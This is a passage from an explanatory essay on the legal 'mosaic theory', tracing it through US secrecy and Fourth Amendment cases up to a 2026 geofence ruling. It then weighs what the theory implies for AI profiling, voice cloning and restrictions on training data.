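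The ruling left the plaintiffs unable to prove that anyone had intercepted their messages. They proposed relying instead on the NSA's watchlists, which had included about 1,200 Americans. Robb refused, partly because the NSA's computers also picked out messages that merely mentioned a listed name.

Judge David Bazelon wanted the full court to rehear the case, objecting that the government could now use secrecy to shield unlawful surveillance from the courts. Senate hearings had already made much of the telegram programme public, and the trial judge, who had heard secret testimony, had ordered the government to answer questions about it. Bazelon read the same secret affidavits as Robb and came to the opposite conclusion, but people outside the court could not read them to judge who was right.

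The Supreme Court adopted the same reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. The request concerned MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on brainwashing and interrogation. The Court allowed the agency to withhold the researchers' names. It also allowed the agency to withhold the names of their universities and other institutions, because someone who knew the field could often work out from the institution who had done the research.

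The Court held that the CIA's director could withhold "superficially innocuous information" if it might help someone identify an intelligence source. Even the agency's subscription to an obscure but publicly available technical journal could qualify, because it would show foreign governments what the CIA was studying. The Court also said judges should defer greatly to the director's decisions, since he knew "the whole picture" and they did not. It added that merely explaining why the CIA was withholding something could give information away.

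The mosaic theory is hard to challenge because the person requesting a record can't see the other pieces of information and may not learn how they fit together. Agencies still rely on it. The Justice Department's case summary *ACLU v. CIA* (2022) quotes an appeals court that accepted CIA redactions because minor details can work like pieces of a jigsaw puzzle.

### Classifying a collection

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets a more precise test for classifying a collection of unclassified items, known as classification by compilation. The collection must reveal an association or relationship that none of the items reveals separately, and which itself meets the usual standards for classification.

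Suppose an air base publishes its canteen's daily meal counts and a separate list of visiting repair crews. Someone who compared the two might learn that the base's aircraft are out of service whenever a certain crew arrives. An official could classify the combination by identifying this new fact and explaining how its release would damage national security, but not merely by saying that the meal counts might someday help someone learn something.

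This is the legal version of the mosaic theory closest to Solove's example of the cancer book and the wig. But it applies only to information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so an official could not use it to classify Carol's podcast page and forum posts.

### Operation Mosaic

The D.C. Circuit's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019) describes a 1982 article by William Webster, then the FBI's director, about Operation Mosaic, an FBI test of whether people could combine harmless-looking records in this way. Webster wrote that readers could combine records released at different times, or add what they already knew, to learn about sensitive sources and investigations. He thought the effect was perhaps greatest in organised crime and foreign spying cases.

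A published result would be valuable because secrecy cases usually rest on officials' predictions of what an adversary could do. But Gradecki (2016) wrote in *Operation Mosaic*, a request for the FBI's records, that the bureau had never released any details or results. The FBI replied that it had no matching documents. The nature of the exercise is also unclear. The Justice Department's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018), a summary of an earlier ruling in the same case, describes it as a "research and public relations effort" from the mid-to-late 1970s.

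Ryan Shapiro, a researcher, also asked for the files. The FBI had internally listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive to one of his searches, but later told him that they were irrelevant or that it had destroyed them. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the FBI had not explained this well enough. The court did not decide whether the test had worked or whether the mosaic theory was sound.

### Practical obscurity

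The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to personal privacy in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company allegedly had links to organised crime. The FBI's file summarised arrests and convictions, most of which had been on public record somewhere, so the journalists argued that Medico had little privacy left to protect.

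The Court disagreed and allowed the FBI to withhold the file. It saw a great difference between records scattered across courthouses and police stations around the country and a computerised summary of them in one place. It used the term "practical obscurity" for the protection records get from being hard to find.

The case falls between the two histories because a government agency was withholding information, as in *Sims*, but to protect the person in the file. The ruling limited only what the FBI had to release, so a journalist could still have compiled the same record by visiting every courthouse. Practical obscurity lasts only as long as searching is slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues' cheap profiling agent shows that little of it may remain for anyone whose records are online.

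### From single journeys to a month of movements

Most later privacy cases concern the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from unreasonable searches and seizures. The police usually need a warrant for anything that counts as a "search". Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have asked whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable.

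Traditionally, people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the police used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car go by.

In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the D.C. Circuit considered a case in which police had tracked Antoine Jones's car by GPS for 28 days. The court reasoned that although strangers could see each trip, the chance of anyone seeing all of them was practically zero. A month of trips also reveals habits that one trip does not, such as whether a person goes to church every week. The court compared this to the government's own argument in secrecy cases and quoted *Sims*. It used the theory that had helped the CIA keep secrets to limit what police could do without a warrant.

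The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but its majority relied on the physical intrusion of attaching the device to the car. Five justices said in separate opinions that long-term tracking could itself invade privacy. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for four of them that short-term tracking on public streets was acceptable and that four weeks was surely too long. He did not say at what point tracking became too long. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing alone, warned that even brief tracking could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic.

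In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court ruled five to four that the police conducted a search when they obtained a robbery suspect's phone-location records from wireless carriers. Phones generate these records whenever they connect to a cell tower. The Court held that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". It found that obtaining seven days of records was enough to count as a search and did not decide whether a shorter period would be.

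The next major case came from Baltimore, where police had hired a company to fly camera planes over the city in daylight. The planes photographed about 90% of the city every second. Each person appeared as a dot, and the company kept the pictures for 45 days. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three other states, held eight to seven that the police conducted a search when they used these pictures.

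The planes did not fly at night, so the police could not follow a dot continuously from one day to the next. The judges thought this gave residents little protection, because people tend to start and end the day at home, and an analyst could use that address to identify the person a dot represented.

### Two hours of location data

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) dealt with a much shorter period. In May 2019, an armed man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Security footage suggested he had been talking on a phone beforehand, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to hand over data on phones that were inside a specified area at a specified time.

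The data came from Location History, an optional Google service with more than 500 million users. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres, and could also estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. The warrant set out three steps:

1. Google gave the police an hour of anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union.
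2. The police chose nine of these, and Google provided two hours of data on each, including places outside the circle.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google provided their names.

One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area afterwards.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search when they obtained this data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion for five justices. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning.

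| Case | What the police used | Period | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Maynard* | GPS tracker on a car | 28 days | Yes, because of the length of tracking |
| *Jones* | The same tracker | 28 days | Yes, because police attached it to the car |
| *Carpenter* | Cell-tower records | At least 7 days | Yes |
| Baltimore | Aerial photographs | Up to 45 days | Yes |
| *Chatrie* | Google's location data | 2 hours | Yes |

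Two hours of Chatrie's data, at one reading every two minutes, contains about 60 readings. Seven days of the records in *Carpenter*, at an average of 101 a day, would contain about 700. Chatrie's readings were each far more precise, but there were too few to show his weekly habits.

### Why the majority rejected a time limit

The government argued that such a short period would reveal little about someone's life. Kagan replied that one visit can be highly private, and repeated Sotomayor's examples from *Jones*. With Location History, the police could also choose a sensitive place, such as a political rally, and ask who had been there.

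Kagan then argued that the Fourth Amendment had never depended on how much the police learned. An officer who opens someone's front door slightly and sees only a rug has still conducted a search, and so had the police in *Katz*, who recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. She added that whether something is a search can't depend on what it turns up, because the police need to know beforehand whether they need a warrant. The government had conceded at the hearing that tracking someone into a home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but officers requesting two hours of data can't know in advance whether the person went home.

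Her next argument matters most for the mosaic theory. Google had recorded its users' movements continuously, so once the police knew when and where a crime had happened, they could request the records for just those hours. Kagan wrote that this made the request more useful to the police but did not reduce the government's power. In her view, the threat to privacy was the government's access to an "all-encompassing database", which she called a "virtual panopticon", after a prison design that lets guards watch any inmate at any time.

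Suppose the police could open any page of anyone's diary. They might read only one page in a given case, but they would have the whole diary to choose from. On Kagan's reasoning, most of the problem would be that access, rather than the number of pages they read.

A time limit would also be hard to apply. Kagan asked whether an officer allowed six hours of data without a warrant could request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. Could state and federal investigators each take six hours?

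The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people usually lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Court created the doctrine in the 1970s for bank records and dialled phone numbers. The government said that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History, and that only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly prompted users to turn it on and told Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not explain how often or how precisely Google would record their location. She added that users treat the data as a personal journal, much like emails or photographs that Google stores for them.

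### Objections from the other justices

Gorsuch asked why tracking someone digitally for an hour or two should be a search when an officer could follow the same person for just as long without a warrant. Kagan answered that an officer can't go back and follow everyone who was near a crime. Gorsuch preferred to treat the data as Chatrie's property. Under Google's terms, it was the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, so Gorsuch considered it one of the "effects" the Fourth Amendment protects. On this approach, neither the length of the tracking nor the size of the database matters.

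Alito argued in dissent that *Carpenter* had depended on three features that were weak or missing here. Two hours of data could not show the whole of anyone's movements. The circle centred on a credit union, a public place, though the data could incidentally include private places. And people could use a phone normally without turning on Location History. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of the dissent but wrote separately that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter*. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only a different part, in which Alito argued that the Court should not have decided the case.

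In *Jones*, Kagan had joined Alito's opinion distinguishing short-term from long-term tracking. Alito now accused the majority of abandoning that distinction. He agreed that a time limit would be hard to draw but thought the majority had only moved the difficulty elsewhere. Bank records can show a person's religion, politics and medical treatment, yet the police can obtain them without a warrant under the Fourth Amendment. Alito asked how courts should treat Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. He also pointed out that one company may now run someone's phone plan, maps and payments and combine the data.

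Alito's strongest objection is that if the danger comes from a database that reveals nearly everything about a person, it is hard to explain why phone locations should have more protection than years of card payments. The majority limited its ruling to phone locations and did not explain where else the reasoning might apply. Alito's prediction of an "upheaval" in the law is less certain, and no other justice joined that part of his dissent.

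### An end to the theory, or a small extension?

*Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, an article by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the ruling "may spell the practical end" of the mosaic theory in Fourth Amendment cases. Courts had struggled to decide how many days of data were too many, and whether cameras and licence-plate readers should have different limits. If two hours of data is enough to count as a search, judges seldom need to decide whether many pieces of data together amount to one.

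*Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, a Just Security commentary from the week of the ruling, instead calls the decision "primarily a modest and incremental expansion of *Carpenter*". On this reading, the Court removed one limit from an existing rule about phone locations and left most other questions open.

Both readings are partly right. Courts no longer need to count days when the police demand phone-location records from a company. But Kagan's argument about the database still depends on combining records. A single location record from Google matters more than a single sighting by an officer because Google has all the other records too, and the police can choose among them. The *Maynard* court looked at what the police had collected about one man, and the *Chatrie* majority also looked at what they could have collected about anyone.

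Older mosaic arguments may also survive for surveillance that starts with isolated observations. One licence-plate photograph on a public road is probably still not a search. If a city links thousands of cameras, a court will have to decide when they become similar to Location History, and it may well ask how much of people's lives they cover. NACDL, the criminal defence lawyers' association that litigated the case, expects the ruling to support new arguments against a range of surveillance technologies, according to its guide *Chatrie v. United States*. The association has an interest in a broad reading, and lower courts may not accept it. The law professor Orin Kerr, a leading critic of the mosaic theory, had argued on the government's side that obtaining Chatrie's records was probably not a search (Kerr 2026, *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*).

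The ruling's immediate effect is limited. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the last two steps were invalid, because the warrant let the police choose whom to investigate further without returning to a judge. The police had first asked for the additional data and names for all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even if Chatrie wins on the warrant's validity, courts may still admit the evidence if the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. Google has also stored Location History on users' own devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

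### Bought data, public data and private searchers

In *Chatrie*, the police used a warrant to make Google hand over data. Police can also buy location data from brokers, which collect it from phone apps and other sources. Just Security notes that the ruling does not address such purchases and that purchased data might reveal as much as the data in *Chatrie*, or far more. Kagan's description of a virtual panopticon could fit a broker's database equally well. But the government could argue that it is buying what any other customer can buy, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether that matters.

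The cases also leave open how the Fourth Amendment applies to a profile that police compile from openly published material. Kagan relied on the fact that Google's users had not shared their movements in the ordinary sense. Carol did share her forum posts, and anyone can read them. If an American police force used an AI agent to link mossyboots to her name, her lawyer could cite *Maynard* and the Baltimore ruling, which treated the combining of publicly visible information as an intrusion in itself. The police could reply that both cases involved recording people's physical movements, while Carol had chosen to write her posts. *Reporters Committee* would help her only by analogy, because it interpreted a law on government records.

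The Fourth Amendment also does not normally restrict private individuals or companies. *Chatrie* limited how the police could obtain Location History but not Google's collection of it. None of these privacy rulings would apply to a stalker who cloned Carol's voice or a company that sold a dossier on her, unless they were acting for the government.

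## What do critics of the mosaic theory say, and do their objections apply to AI?

The Fourth Amendment rulings do not bind private AI developers, but a legislature could borrow the mosaic theory for a law on AI, for example by restricting datasets whose individually harmless items could together identify someone. Such a law would face objections that lawyers have raised for two decades. Critics mostly doubt that anyone can turn the theory into a workable rule, though few deny that combined facts reveal more than separate ones.

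### Can zeros add up to something?

Judge David Sentelle of the D.C. Circuit attacked the theory's basic idea. He disagreed with his court's ruling in *Maynard* that 28 days of GPS tracking was a search. Lawfare, a website on national-security law, quotes him: "The sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." In his view, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in a single trip on a public road, so they have none in a month of trips.

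That isn't true of information, though it may be true of legal protection if courts choose to add it up that way. Suppose the code for a school's alarm is 4821. Someone writes a random number, 3907, on one slip of paper and the remainder, 0914, on another. Either slip alone is consistent with all 10,000 possible codes, so it reveals nothing, but anyone with both can add them to get the code. Carol's podcast page and mossyboots's posts are similar, since neither alone reveals who wrote the complaints.

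Most facts about a person carry more than zero identifying information anyway. This is commonly measured in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. Picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits. Carol's job provides 6.6 bits, her sex and age band 4.3, her whippet 7.6 and her district 3.3, for a total of about 22. A reviewer who checked each fact separately, whether in training documents or in chatbot answers, would pass them all because none comes close to 20 bits.

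### Which pieces count together?

Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, accepts that combining facts can reveal intimate details. His objection is that courts have no principled way to decide which pieces to group, over what period, or when the total becomes a search. Suppose a court drew the line at seven days of GPS tracking. He asks how it would treat these cases:

- The police track a suspect for five days, give up, and track the same person for three more days a few years later.
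- State investigators track someone for five days, and then federal investigators do so for another five.
- The police use GPS for six days, phone records for three and an officer on foot for one.

If a device records for only one hour a day over 28 days, courts could count that as 28 days or 28 hours. The same tracking period could produce more data on a suspect who drives all day than on one who hardly uses the car. Courts would also have to decide whether the search happens when the police collect the data or only when someone analyses it.

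Kerr thinks courts should decide that a technique is either always a search or never one. He points to *Katz*, in which the Supreme Court did not distinguish between short and long periods of bugging. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls his objections to *Maynard* forceful but argues that some version of the mosaic theory will be necessary as technology makes it easier to combine observations.

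In his 2026 brief in *Chatrie*, Kerr adds that how invasive a new fact is "always depends on what else we know". Carol's four facts are an example. A searcher who picks at random from everyone who fits has a 37% chance of choosing her after learning her job, her age band and that she has a whippet, and an 88% chance after also learning her district. The district seems the invasive fact, although 100,000 people live there. If the searcher had learned about the whippet last, the chance would have risen from 2% to 88%, and the whippet would have seemed the invasive one.

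No developer could check training data for every harmful combination of documents, which is a serious problem for governance. A billion documents make about 500 quadrillion possible pairs, and the document that completes a harmful combination may be in another company's dataset or not yet written. A developer could still keep apart a few kinds of data that are known to be dangerous together, such as medical records and voter lists.

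Capability governance can avoid much of the problem by looking at what a service produces. A tester can ask who mossyboots is and check whether the service names Carol, without having to list the pages it used. But a rule limiting how many questions a user may ask about one person would raise Kerr's puzzles again, because the user could spread the questions over several accounts, services or months. An always-or-never rule would be easier to apply. It might forbid services from naming the private person behind a pseudonymous account, however few facts they needed, though this would also block a fraud victim trying to trace the fraudster.

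As Kerr had urged, the majority in *Chatrie* refused to set a time limit, but it still held that the police had conducted a search. The law professor Matthew Tokson (2026) notes in *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* that the Court also rejected Kerr's argument that users had voluntarily disclosed their locations to Google.

### Who should draw the line?

Kerr also objects to drawing the line according to what people expect. The judges who favoured a mosaic approach in *Maynard* and *Jones* used three different standards: whether a stranger could have seen as much, whether the investigation would surprise the public, and whether the government could learn private details more or less at will. Most people know little about police surveillance, and Kerr suggests they get many of their ideas from television dramas.

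People's expectations of AI are no more reliable, as Wang and Feamster's study showed. If a law protected Carol's posts only when a reasonable person would not expect anyone to link them to her, her protection would depend on similar guesses and could shrink as people got used to the technology.

Kerr's last main argument is that legislatures are better placed than courts to regulate new technology, because they can consult experts, correct their mistakes and draw arbitrary lines. He adds that mosaic rulings might discourage legislatures from acting, but his evidence, as he admits, is thin. Some bills on GPS tracking seemed to stall after *Jones*. His objection is to judges applying the theory under the Constitution, so if anything it supports a statute on AI.

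The law professor Christopher Slobogin has proposed a statute that would generally require a warrant for tracking that lasts more than 48 hours. He took the figure from the time that police may hold an arrested person before consulting a judge. *When Enough Is Enough* (Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, 2014) calls this limit arbitrary because it has nothing to do with how intrusive the tracking is. The criticism of the number is fair, but people can at least follow a clear rule. A legislature could likewise limit how many facts a commercial service may compile about a private person, though it would need evidence to choose a sensible limit.

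### Everything known, or just the amount collected?

In *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (2020), Tokson replies to Kerr by separating two versions of the theory. The strong form counts everything the government knows about a person. Under it, looking at John's utility records might be a search if the government already knew that he saw a podiatrist and ate pretzels. The weak form considers only how much information a particular piece of surveillance collects. Tokson agrees with Kerr that courts should reject the strong form, but he would keep the weak form as one factor, along with how intimate the information is and how much the surveillance costs.

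He supports this with preliminary counts of decisions that cited *Carpenter*. Only seven of more than 600 used the phrase "mosaic theory" or something like it. Three of the seven rejected the theory (two of them in the same case), two accepted it, one criticised it but more or less applied it, and one mentioned it in passing. Tokson analysed about 550 of the decisions in more detail, and 139 of these applied *Carpenter* to reach a new conclusion about a search. In 71 of the 139, the court considered the amount of data, and none of the other 68 rejected doing so. Overall, he counts roughly 73 in favour of the theory and 3 against.

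That score probably overstates the agreement. The judges in the 68 opinions may not have mentioned the amount because they disliked the idea or because they didn't need it, and Tokson accepts that such dislike is hard to detect. Courts can also agree that the amount matters without agreeing on how much is too much. Tokson's account can therefore be consistent with Kerr's, who wrote in 2026 that lower courts were divided over the theory and that those applying it relied on a feeling that something like a search had happened.

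For AI, the strong form would require a developer to know everything else anyone could find out about Carol, which is impossible. The weak form is more practical. A rule could limit the number of documents about one private person in a dataset, or the length of the profiles a service may produce. Chen and colleagues' agent listed dozens of facts per person, so a limit of ten facts would make such profiles much less useful.

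The amount of data is still a poor guide to some harms. Carol's whippet provides more than twice as many bits of information as her district, although each is a single fact. Linking her to mossyboots might take only two documents, and cloning her voice might take ten seconds of speech. A limit on the amount of data would be most effective against long profiles and would do almost nothing to prevent voice cloning.

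### Measuring where a mosaic begins

Bellovin and colleagues, three computer scientists and a law professor, used machine learning to try to answer Kerr's question about thresholds. They propose that a mosaic exists once the collected data allow sufficiently accurate predictions about private matters. To find that point, a researcher would train a model on other people's location records and plot its accuracy against how long the tracking lasts.

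Bellovin and colleagues cite a 2012 study of phone data in which accuracy at predicting ethnicity changed little for five weeks, then jumped, and jumped again after about 27 weeks. Accuracy at identifying someone's partner improved sharply after five days. Bellovin and colleagues would look for the point where the curve bends upwards, because more tracking then reveals disproportionately more. If accuracy after each of five days was 50%, 52%, 54%, 64% and 66%, the jump on the fourth day would mark the point where the mosaic forms. But some of the curves in the 2012 study had no such bend, so this method won't always give an answer.

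They also suggest a threshold of 50%, above which a prediction is more likely to be right than wrong. This ignores how well someone could guess without any data. If a disease affects one person in 100, guessing that a stranger doesn't have it will be right 99% of the time. Tracking that raised the estimated chance of the disease from 1% to 40% would reveal a great deal but stay below the threshold. A better measure would be how much the data improve on the best guess without them.

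Bellovin and colleagues tentatively suggest an upper limit of one week for location tracking, because people's routines tend to repeat weekly. They had not tested this with the questions that police would ask and were unsure whether such an experiment was possible. They also cite a study that used three days of GPS data to infer the purpose of people's trips with 93% accuracy, so a week may be too long.

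Another study they rely on, *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), points to a much lower threshold. De Montjoye and colleagues found that four points from coarse phone-tower records could single out 95% of people. If three people walk from one square to another, their records match up to that point. If they then go to three different neighbourhoods, one more point tells them apart. Google recorded Okello Chatrie's position about every two minutes, so four readings would cover less than ten minutes. Readings that close together would distinguish fewer people than four spread over several weeks.

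The two thresholds differ because they measure different things. Four points can show which record belongs to someone whose whereabouts the searcher partly knows, while a week of data reveals a routine. Kerr had already argued that courts would first have to choose a standard, and an accuracy curve cannot determine which one they should choose. beSpacific, a legal research blog, lists his rebuttal to the paper by Bellovin and colleagues under the title *No, machine learning doesn't resolve how the mosaic theory applies*. Bellovin defends the paper in a blog post, *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014). He agrees that it did not settle whether courts should adopt the theory, but maintains that it showed that mosaics exist and gave some basis for saying when they form.

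The threshold also moves as methods improve, and Bellovin and colleagues say researchers would have to recalculate it at least every few years. In Lermen and colleagues' strictest LinkedIn test, the language-model system correctly linked hundreds of times as many people as an older method, so a limit on training data based on what older methods could do would have been far too lax.

Measurement is more useful for capability governance because lawmakers can choose what to measure. They might require that a public chatbot correctly name no more than a fixed share of volunteers from their pseudonymous accounts. Testers could repeat this with each new model.

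### A claim that nobody can disprove

David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, calls the theory "essentially valid" but criticises how government agencies have used it. He argues that they have used it to make claims that no evidence could disprove and that tend to be too broad. Agencies began to use the theory more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he wants judges to examine their claims more closely.

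An agency can always suggest that some unnamed adversary might hold the missing pieces. If it withholds a document, nobody finds out whether the fear was justified, and even if it releases the document and nothing bad happens, the adversary may still be waiting.

Both sides could misuse this argument in debates about AI. A regulator could object to any dataset, even one of gardening podcasts, because it might be revealing when combined with other data. A developer could refuse to describe its training data because the details might help an attacker. One safeguard would be to adopt a rule like the American one on classifying collections of unclassified items, which requires an official to identify the new fact that the collection reveals. A regulator would then have to say what a model could learn or do with the data, and whom that would affect.

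Claims about AI are also easier to test than secrecy claims, because researchers can play the adversary themselves. Wen and Li did this when they tried to identify the people behind Anthropic's published interviews. The result of such a test applies only to the models and search tools of the time. A failed search does not prove that the interviews are safe, but a regulator can check it and repeat it later.

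### From a fact to a rule

Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that it is uncontroversial that insignificant pieces of information can become significant when combined. The controversy starts when governments use this fact as an argument. They have used it to withhold information from the public, to silence people who would otherwise have a right to speak, and to collect information that people would otherwise keep private.

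The same fact could justify very different AI policies, such as removing forum posts from training data, closing the forum's archive to researchers, or even collecting more data. To catch someone who splits a search for Carol into 20 innocent-looking questions, a chatbot company would have to store and link its users' questions, which would give it a file on each user.

Anyone arguing for one of these policies needs evidence of how often the harm happens, how much the policy would reduce it and what drawbacks it would have. Removing varied speech from training data, for example, could make synthetic voices worse for patients with unusual accents. Monitoring chatbot users might protect Carol but would reduce the privacy of many people who have never looked for her.

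### Pieces about Carol and pieces about strangers

In every case that produced the mosaic theory, the pieces of information were about the target. The police collected Antoine Jones's movements to learn about Jones, and a foreign government could have compared the NSA's answers to learn about the NSA. AI models sometimes rely on information about the target, but often they don't.

| How a model could target Carol | Material about Carol | Does the mosaic theory fit? |
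|---|---|---|
| Memorising a page about her | One page, perhaps in several versions | Poorly, because the model only repeats what the page says |
| Joining facts during training | Her podcast page and forum posts | Well |
| Using a general skill to build a dossier | Many pages, found by searching | Well, but the pieces can come from outside the training data |
| Using a general skill to clone her voice or face | One clip or photograph | Poorly |

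The mosaic theory best fits models that combine facts about a person during training, but there is little evidence so far that models do this with private people. The theory also fits dossier building, and the evidence that models can do that is much stronger. An agent that searches the web combines the facts while someone is using it, so the theory supports rules on searches and profiles more than rules on training data.

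Voice cloning differs because the training data consist almost entirely of other people's recordings. As in a mosaic, those recordings combine into something that none of them provides alone, but the result is a skill that contains no information about Carol. The recordings are also interchangeable. A developer could replace 1,000 of the speakers with 1,000 similar ones and get much the same model, whereas replacing Carol's forum posts with another teacher's would destroy the link to her.

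In an ordinary mosaic, the data comes from the person at risk, so a right to delete it offers some protection. With cloning, Carol is at risk because of recordings of thousands of strangers, which she has no right to delete. Those strangers may have no reason to object, since their recordings have not been used against them.

*Chatrie* is a closer comparison than the older mosaic cases, because Justice Kagan objected mainly to the police's power to look up anyone in Google's database. A cloning model gives its user a similar power over anyone with a short recording online. The comparison is imperfect because a cloning model doesn't need to contain anything about the people at risk, whereas Google's database contained their movements.

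### A mosaic claim that could fail

Researchers can find out whether a model's ability depends on pieces about the target by removing different data and training the model again.

| What the researchers remove | If the ability depends on pieces about Carol | If it is a general skill |
|---|---|---|
| Everything about Carol | Falls sharply | Hardly changes |
| The same amount about random strangers | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
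| Most recordings or text from other people | Falls if the model can no longer read or reason well | Falls sharply |

The first row distinguishes the two explanations, and the second shows whether losing Carol's data matters more than losing any other data. VALL-E could clone the voices of people it had never trained on, which fits the right-hand column.

A general skill may still depend on a combination of different kinds of data. Jia and colleagues' cloning system, for example, trained on recordings both with and without transcripts. To test whether cloning needs both, researchers could train four versions of a system and measure how often a speaker-verification program accepts each version's clones as the real person. These results are made up:

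| Training data | Clones accepted |
|---|---|
| Neither kind in quantity | 1% |
| Many speakers, no transcripts | 1% |
| Few speakers, with transcripts | 4% |
| Both kinds | 60% |

If the two kinds of data only added their separate effects, the last version would score 4%. The other 56 percentage points would come from combining them. This would be a mosaic of types of data, and it would give a regulator a reason to look at the combination even if each type seemed harmless on its own.

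To make the claim falsifiable, the researchers would have to state it precisely before training. They might predict that the combination adds at least 20 points for people who are absent from the training data and whose reference samples last ten seconds. A result of five points would count against the claim. They would also need to train each version several times, since results can vary by chance, and give all four versions the same total amount of data, filling any gaps with unrelated recordings. Otherwise the last version might do better just from having more data.

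Such experiments are expensive for large models, as Verma and colleagues' cost estimate for image models suggests. Smaller models are cheaper to train but may lack abilities that larger ones have. Researchers should also fine-tune each finished version on a modest amount of the missing data and test it again, because anyone who downloads the model could do the same.

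## Would restricting training data remove these capabilities?

Restricting training data would mostly not remove these capabilities. It can stop a model from memorising Carol's podcast page, and it can keep a whole subject, such as virology, out of a language model. But it does much less when a user supplies a recording, a photograph or search results, because the model then needs only general skills learned from other people's data.

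### When one person opts out

In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people withdraw their recordings from a voice-cloning model. They trained a version of VoiceBox, which can copy a voice from a three-second clip, on 50,000 hours of English speech. They then removed ten of the speakers, each with about 20 minutes of recordings, and retrained the model from scratch.

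| Version of the model | Clones' similarity to the ten speakers | Clones' similarity to people never in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| Trained again without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 |
| Original, then taught to ignore the ten voices | 0.169 | 0.631 |

The retrained model copied the ten speakers almost as well as before. Recordings of two different people score roughly 0.17 on this measure, so leaving the speakers out of the training data moved the score only about 4% of the way from a good clone to a stranger's voice. The last row shows a different technique, machine unlearning, which changes a model after it has been trained.

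Retraining without someone's data is the usual standard for deletion, because the model then treats that person like anyone else who was not in its training data. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) uses this standard for speech recognition, where it makes sense. It would not protect Carol from cloning, because cloning also works on people who were not in the training data.

Opting out works better against memorisation. If a developer drops Carol's podcast page and the near-copies in podcast directories before training, the model can't memorise them. But the usual opt-out is a signal set by a website's owner or hosting platform, so Carol would have to persuade the podcast host, the directories, her school and the forum to set one. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found opt-outs from AI training on about 1.3% of the sites it could reach, and estimated that it missed at most another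 0.4%.

Developers can honour these signals with little loss of performance. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without the pages that had opted out by January 2025. The models had almost the same general knowledge, although leaving out major publishers hurt performance in fields such as biomedical research. Opt-outs at this level would therefore hardly affect a general skill such as reading and comparing forum posts.

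Removing one person's details from training data can expose someone else's. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) that a model trained without certain personal details sometimes memorised other people's details instead. A developer who deletes Carol's email address would therefore need to test the retrained model for other people's addresses as well as hers.

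### Leaving out a whole subject

The best evidence that data filtering can work comes from removing dangerous biology from language models' training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with the subject, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In a milder version, a small classifier screened the documents flagged in the last phase of training and restored roughly half. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

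When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects. The filtered models remained resistant to relearning the missing material even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of it. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

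In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving its knowledge of biology. If a gardening article mentions a drug's side effects in one sentence, their method hides that sentence and keeps the rest of the article.

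An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with word-level filtering, which had 1.8 billion parameters, using about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The model with word-level filtering scored around chance on medical exam questions and slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology. Restoring its medical ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as restoring a model that had gone through a leading unlearning method. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, although even the largest was small by current standards.

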